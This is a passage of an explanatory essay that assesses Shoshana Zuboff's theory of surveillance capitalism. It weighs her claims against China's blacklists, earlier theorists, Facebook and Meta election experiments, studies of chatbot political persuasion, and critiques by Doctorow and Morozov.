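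Zuboff also conflates Sesame Credit with the official blacklist of "judgment defaulters." Sesame Credit, which by her account had more than 400 million users, was a commercial program from Alibaba's financial affiliate that offered perks such as car rental without a deposit. The courts compile the blacklist, which covers people who have not complied with a judgment, typically by failing to pay a debt. Sesame Credit lowered the scores of people on the blacklist, but a low score did not put anyone on it.

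Zuboff cites a Chinese newspaper report that the blacklist had stopped people from flying 6.15 million times since 2013, and an official who said that 10 percent of those listed had begun to pay what they owed. She comments that "economies of action were performing to plan". But a debtor who pays in order to fly again knows what the penalty is and how to end it. This is legal punishment enforced through a ticketing database, and people can object to its harshness without believing that it works below anyone's awareness.

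Events in Xinjiang are a more serious test of her contrast. From 2017 the Chinese authorities detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps and subjected them to political indoctrination. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch analyzed an app that connected the police to a central data system, which flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Zuboff had written of the debtors' blacklist that "no one is sent to a reeducation camp", but in Xinjiang the state combined sensors, databases and predictions with camps and forced indoctrination.

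An advertising company avoids terror because it has no use for it and no police force, not because the equipment Zuboff calls Big Other makes "certainty without terror" more likely. This supports her decision to separate the equipment from whoever directs it, but it also makes the contrast with totalitarianism less secure, because someone else could take control of the equipment.

### Is the power unprecedented?

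Zuboff writes that there is "no historical precedent for instrumentarianism", but other writers had worried about domination without violence long before Google. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild despotism that would look after its citizens' pleasures and cover society with a network of small rules. It would soften and guide people's wills rather than break them, until they no longer took the trouble to think for themselves. Tocqueville was describing a protective central government, but the effect on its citizens is close to what Zuboff fears.

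Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), studied how prisons, schools, factories and armies train people through observation and routine. A prisoner who may be under observation at any moment starts to police himself. Zuboff can distinguish instrumentarian power from discipline of this kind, because the prisoner must know and absorb a rule, while phone users may not know that anyone is steering them. It is harder to distinguish from a form of government Foucault discussed in his 1979 lectures, which would act on people's surroundings instead of subduing them from within. He mentioned Skinner when discussing it.

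Gilles Deleuze came closer still in a short 1990 essay on "societies of control". He described a city his colleague Félix Guattari had imagined, where residents use an electronic card to pass through barriers. The card might not work on some days or at some hours, and a computer tracks where everyone is. A lender who remotely disables a borrower's car exercises a similar kind of control. Deleuze also named marketing as an instrument of social control.

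The American political theorist Sheldon Wolin drew a contrast much like Zuboff's but, unlike her, kept the word "totalitarianism". His "inverted totalitarianism", which he developed in *Democracy Incorporated* (2008), is a partnership of corporations and the state that keeps elections and does without mass terror. Hitler and Stalin mobilized the population, whereas this system encourages citizens to be passive. Wolin still called it totalitarianism because he thought it could extend its reach over the whole of society.

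Zuboff could reply that earlier writers only predicted this kind of power, so their work doesn't show a precedent for it. That is a fair answer to Tocqueville and Deleuze, who were mostly describing a future, but less so to Foucault and Wolin, who studied institutions that already existed. Private companies now continuously record the behavior of billions of individuals, experiment on them and sell the results. This combination is new enough to justify a new term, but it doesn't support the claim that the past offers no guide.

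At the end of the book, Zuboff herself uses an old term, calling surveillance capitalism a tyranny. Estefania (2020) points out in *El dinero te vigila* that the idea comes from Arendt. Arendt's tyrant rules as one against all, and the people he oppresses are equal only in having no power. This description fits "equivalence without equality" well, and tyranny in this sense does not require camps or an ideology.

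### "Totalitarians-for-profit"

When Zuboff's book came out, it differed from other warnings about democracy. According to Blue Labyrinths' *Zuboff's Dystopia* (2026), Arendt's idea of totalitarianism dominated such discussions at the time, while Zuboff described numbness and a loss of agency rather than political oppression, and mentioned Brexit and Donald Trump only in passing.

Zuboff has put more weight on politics since the book. *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (Zuboff, 2022) describes the largest technology companies as a "political-economic institutional order" in a fight to the death with democracy. This description weakens the book's contrast between a political project and a market project, though an organization can have political power without wanting to possess anyone's soul.

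In July 2026 Zuboff published an essay in the Spanish newspaper *El País*, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*. Its full headline calls technology leaders "totalitarians-for-profit", and the Spanish cover called the phenomenon "Totalitarismo con ánimo de lucro" (totalitarianism for profit). The introduction blames a group of corporate power brokers for democratic collapse around the world and calls for abolishing business practices that do unacceptable harm to people, as societies abolished child labor and slavery.

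Zuboff had urged critics of Google and Facebook to stop using this word. If it means that the companies' leaders seek total reach for the sake of profit, only her label for their ambitions has changed since 2019. If it means that they now rule through terror or demand inner devotion, she has abandoned her distinction between instrumentarian and totalitarian power. The headline fits either reading, and newspaper editors often write headlines, so she may not have chosen the word.

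## Does instrumentarian power threaten autonomy and democracy?

Zuboff thinks that it does, and her case runs from Chapter 10 to the end of the book. She never sets it out formally, but it has four steps:

1. A democracy can govern itself only if its citizens can form their own intentions and act on them.
2. Companies profit by changing what people do without their noticing, and people can't judge or refuse an influence they are unaware of.
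3. The knowledge that makes this possible gathers in a few private companies that nobody elected.
4. Democracy therefore wears away from within, even if elections and parliaments carry on as before.

In the third step, Zuboff answers three questions that she asks throughout the book: "Who knows? Who decides? Who decides who decides?" She says that the companies currently know, that they decided by themselves to collect the data, and that their economic power lets them keep deciding because no law stops them. This would be a problem for democracy even if the companies were bad at changing behavior, since voters can't easily make rules for systems they can't inspect. But most of the danger she describes depends on the second step, which experiments can test.

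### Two rights

In Chapter 11, Zuboff proposes a right to the future tense, meaning a person's ability to form an intention, promise it and act on it. Her example is her own promise to finish the book, which will exist only if she keeps choosing to write it. To explain why nobody needed such a right before, she cites the philosopher John Searle, who argues that societies turn a basic feature of life into a formal right only when something threatens it, which is why nobody has declared a right to breathe.

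She illustrates the loss with a story from Belleville, Illinois. In 2016 Pat and Stanford Kipping, an elderly couple, owed their credit union $350 on a 1998 Buick and could not make the $95 monthly payment. Jim Ford, who was sent to repossess the car, learned that they were choosing between it and their medicine and offered to pay the debt himself. An online appeal then raised enough to pay off the car and give them another $1,000. If the lender had disabled the car remotely, Zuboff writes, nobody would have heard their story.

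The story is a good argument for keeping people involved in decisions about debt, but it does not fit Zuboff's second step. Disabling a borrower's car is coercion and can be cruel, but it is not hidden, because the driver knows exactly what has happened and why.

The second right, in Chapter 17, is a right to sanctuary, a refuge where nobody is watching. Zuboff thinks that people need such a place to develop an inner life, and that connected devices are removing it from the home. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment limits government searches but does little to restrain a company whose customers have accepted its terms. In The Irish Times' *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie* (2023), she again calls for this right, arguing that individuals cannot realistically opt out by themselves. She hopes the European Union's recent laws on digital services and markets will be steps toward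 it.

The right to sanctuary would be easier to enforce than the right to the future tense. A court can find out whether a smart speaker recorded a conversation in someone's kitchen, but it would struggle to establish whether a person's intention was their own.

### The "coup from above"

In chapter 18, Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism as a "coup from above" that overthrows the people's sovereignty but not the state. She gives two main reasons. First, defenders of free markets such as Friedrich Hayek argued that businesses should be free because nobody could know enough to direct an economy, but surveillance capitalist companies demand the same freedom while gathering the knowledge that Hayek thought impossible. Second, these companies depend less on the public as workers and customers. General Motors employed more people in the depths of the Great Depression than Google or Facebook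 did at their highest market values.

In her 2022 article, Zuboff describes the development of surveillance capitalism in four stages. Companies first turn human behavior into something they can sell, then concentrate the computing power and expertise needed to learn from it. In the third stage they change behavior remotely, and in the fourth they start to overrule governments. At each stage they take over functions of government and cause new social harms. She concludes that a society can have surveillance capitalism or democracy, but not both.

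Her examples of the fourth stage include Apple and Google's conduct during the Covid-19 pandemic. Several governments wanted phone apps that would send records of who had been near whom to a central health database. The two companies, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, supported only a design that kept most of this information on the phones. Private companies overruled elected governments, but they did so by controlling the phones' software, not by predicting or modifying anyone's behavior, and the design they insisted on collected less data than the one the governments wanted.

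Zuboff's claim that only one of surveillance capitalism and democracy can survive is also stronger than her evidence. Democracies have survived for long periods alongside powerful industries that they regulated late and badly. Her claim would hold only if the companies could stop voters and lawmakers from restraining them, which again depends on how well they can steer people's behavior.

### Two Facebook experiments

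Zuboff takes her main measurements of the companies' influence from two Facebook experiments. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the first. On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly divided every adult American user who logged in into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and photos of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the photos, and 613,000 saw no message.

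The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The message without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment produced 340,000 extra votes, or about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. Of these, 60,000 came directly from the message and 280,000 came from people influencing their close friends.

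An effect this small can still decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If a platform showed such a message only to a million supporters of one candidate and raised their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, that candidate would gain 3,900 votes. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard expert on internet law whom Zuboff cites, warned that Facebook could quietly engineer an election.

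This effect is still very far from the "guaranteed outcomes" that Zuboff says companies are approaching. For every 1,000 people who saw the faces, about four more voted, and Facebook could not have predicted which four. A platform with this kind of influence can tip a close election without being sure of changing any particular person's behavior.

Users could see the message, a reminder that it was Election Day and a request to vote. But they did not know that they were in an experiment or that others saw something different. This is dangerous because a partisan version would look the same to each person who received it.

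The second experiment ran for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers from Cornell University wanted to know whether emotions spread through the news feed. Facebook withheld a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some of the 689,003 users, and posts containing negative words from others. It withheld a similar share of posts at random from control groups. The experiment led Verma, the editor of the journal that published it, to make a public statement in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

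People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words they wrote, and a slightly higher share of negative words. Removing negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were about 0.02 of a standard deviation. Software counted the words, so the experiment measured what people wrote rather than how they felt.

Facebook's experiment is better evidence of missing oversight than of great power. Zuboff describes the groups as seeing "mostly positive" or "predominantly negative" messages, which makes the treatment sound stronger than it was. She is right that users could not have noticed it. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but Verma wrote that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not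 have to follow the federal rules for research on human subjects. Congress had laid the basis for those rules in 1974, when Americans were alarmed about behavior modification in prisons and hospitals.

Zuboff also cites a Facebook document, leaked in Australia in 2017, in which the company told advertisers it could detect when young people felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people by mood. Even if the document was accurate about detecting moods, it did not show how much more these young people bought as a result.

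### The 2020 election

Much larger tests followed Zuboff's book. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarizes three experiments that academics and Meta, Facebook's owner, ran on consenting users for three months. One showed people the newest posts first instead of a personalized feed. They spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources but 43 percent less uncivil content. The second removed reshared posts, which cut the political news people saw by more than half. The third reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. None of the experiments detectably changed political polarization.

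In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users, and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online, but its effects on turnout and polarization were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, as Nieman Lab reported, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. In another experiment, researchers removed all political ads from people's feeds for the same six weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates.

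These results count against the idea that a feed can quickly change people's political views. They count less against Zuboff's commercial theory, which concerns behavior rather than beliefs, because changing the feed did affect how long people stayed and what they clicked, which is the behavior an advertising company most wants to influence.

Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the Meta project, pointed out that three months might be too short to see an effect, or that the platforms might already have had their effect over many years. A 2026 experiment on X supports the second possibility and suggests that a test that only switches an algorithm off can miss its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues) found that switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks moved some of their opinions in a conservative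 direction. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, partly because people had started following conservative activists and continued to follow them.

### Chatbots and personal data

Conversational AI is more persuasive than a feed. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for a presidential candidate. A bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about ten points.

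Zuboff's theory predicts that detailed knowledge of a person adds greatly to this power. The evidence so far is mixed but mostly against her. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did not reliably outperform human debaters.

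Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested the question on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 AI models about political issues. Personalizing the arguments increased their persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, had a much larger effect, but the most persuasive versions also made more false claims.

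Neither team had years of someone's searches, purchases and movements, so richer data might increase the effect. But the AI changed people's minds by giving them reasons, some of them false. The danger in that is mass misinformation, which people can notice and check, unlike a cue that works below awareness.

### Is monopoly the real problem?

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' sales talk too seriously. Advertisers pay for persuasion, so the companies tell them they can change people's minds. Much of what the companies do, he says, is find people. A refrigerator maker that can reach people already looking for refrigerators will sell more of them without persuading anyone to want one.

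Doctorow thinks the companies' power comes mainly from monopoly. A company whose search engine determines what nearly everyone sees first can mislead people without any special insight into their minds. He wants governments to break up the largest companies and require their services to work with those of competitors, so that users can leave without losing touch with their friends.

The experiments support Doctorow's view of persuasion, and Apple and Google's dispute with governments fits his account better than Zuboff's. On remedies, though, Zuboff reasonably warns in her 2022 article that antitrust law treats the problem as one of economic concentration alone, while these companies also gain social and governing power. Breaking up an advertising company could leave five smaller ones competing to collect more data. Doctorow could answer that smaller companies would have less money to lobby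 against privacy laws. Antitrust and privacy laws work better together than either does alone.

### What about ordinary capitalism?

In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov argues that Zuboff attributes too much to surveillance and too little to capitalism. In his view, companies seek profit and dominance by whatever means work, and a company that stopped collecting data could still exploit its workers or crush its competitors. He also finds her account circular because it says companies extract data because surveillance capitalism requires it, but defines surveillance capitalism as the system in which companies extract data.

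Zuboff says in Chapter 11 that the old pressures of profit, growth and competition still operate, but through new methods. This is a fair reply to the first charge, because her theory explains why a thermostat company would want to know when its customers are at home, which capitalism in general does not explain.

Morozov is more convincing when he says that Zuboff makes earlier capitalism look too kind. She praises Henry Ford's five-dollar day, which roughly doubled many workers' pay in 1914, as a sign that companies once depended on the public's prosperity. But Ford sent investigators into workers' homes to check on their drinking, savings and family life before they could qualify for the full amount. One of her main examples of earlier capitalism therefore included surveillance and an attempt to change behavior.

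### When does influence reduce autonomy?

Steering people does not necessarily take away their autonomy. Friends, teachers and advertisements influence everyone, and many people welcome an alarm clock or a reminder to take their medicine. Some of the people who voted because of Facebook's message had probably meant to vote but forgotten. The message helped them do what they already intended, and so served what Zuboff calls the right to the future tense.

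Zuboff judges whether influence threatens autonomy by whether people are aware of it. She cites a study by two Cambridge researchers in which the ability to think ahead was the best predictor of resistance to persuasion, and she concludes that companies must work around people's awareness to make money. But awareness alone can't settle whether autonomy is threatened. A shopper may lose very little from slow supermarket music that she never notices. A gambler may understand exactly how a slot machine works and still be unable to stop.

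Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a narrower test in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. By this standard, an honest reminder is harmless, but an advertisement timed to reach a teenager when she is least confident is manipulative whether or not she buys anything. Zuboff has a better argument with this test than with her general one, because she can condemn particular practices without showing that they work on most people. However, the test doesn't support the conclusion that people in general are losing the ability to govern themselves.

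### AI and the call for abolition

In a December 2025 interview with *El País*, Zuboff presented artificial intelligence (AI) as a continuation of surveillance capitalism. Her 2022 article had already placed AI in the second of four stages, in which companies use the data they have taken to build systems that nobody else can match.

The AI industry continues surveillance capitalism in some respects. Several of the same companies lead the field, and AI developers took enormous amounts of writing and images from the internet without asking the people who made them. But novels and encyclopedia articles are not behavioral surplus, and a company that sells chatbot subscriptions has less need to predict what its users will buy. Advertising would bring the business closer to Zuboff's model, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

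Zuboff wants to abolish the extraction of data itself. She argues that regulators who tackle disinformation, loss of privacy and polarization one at a time will fail, because all three come from the same business operations. But it is hard to define what the law would abolish. A search engine needs records of past searches to correct spelling, and the same records can help it target ads. A workable ban would have to cover uses as well as collection. The European Union has made a modest start by prohibiting platforms from using profiles of children to target ads at them.

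Zuboff's announced book on AI had not appeared by early December 2026. A bookseller had earlier listed her book for September 24, 2026, and Profile Books lists an untitled book by her for March 18, 2027. The publisher's description covers the struggle between surveillance capitalism and democracy but does not mention AI, so the untitled book may be a different one.
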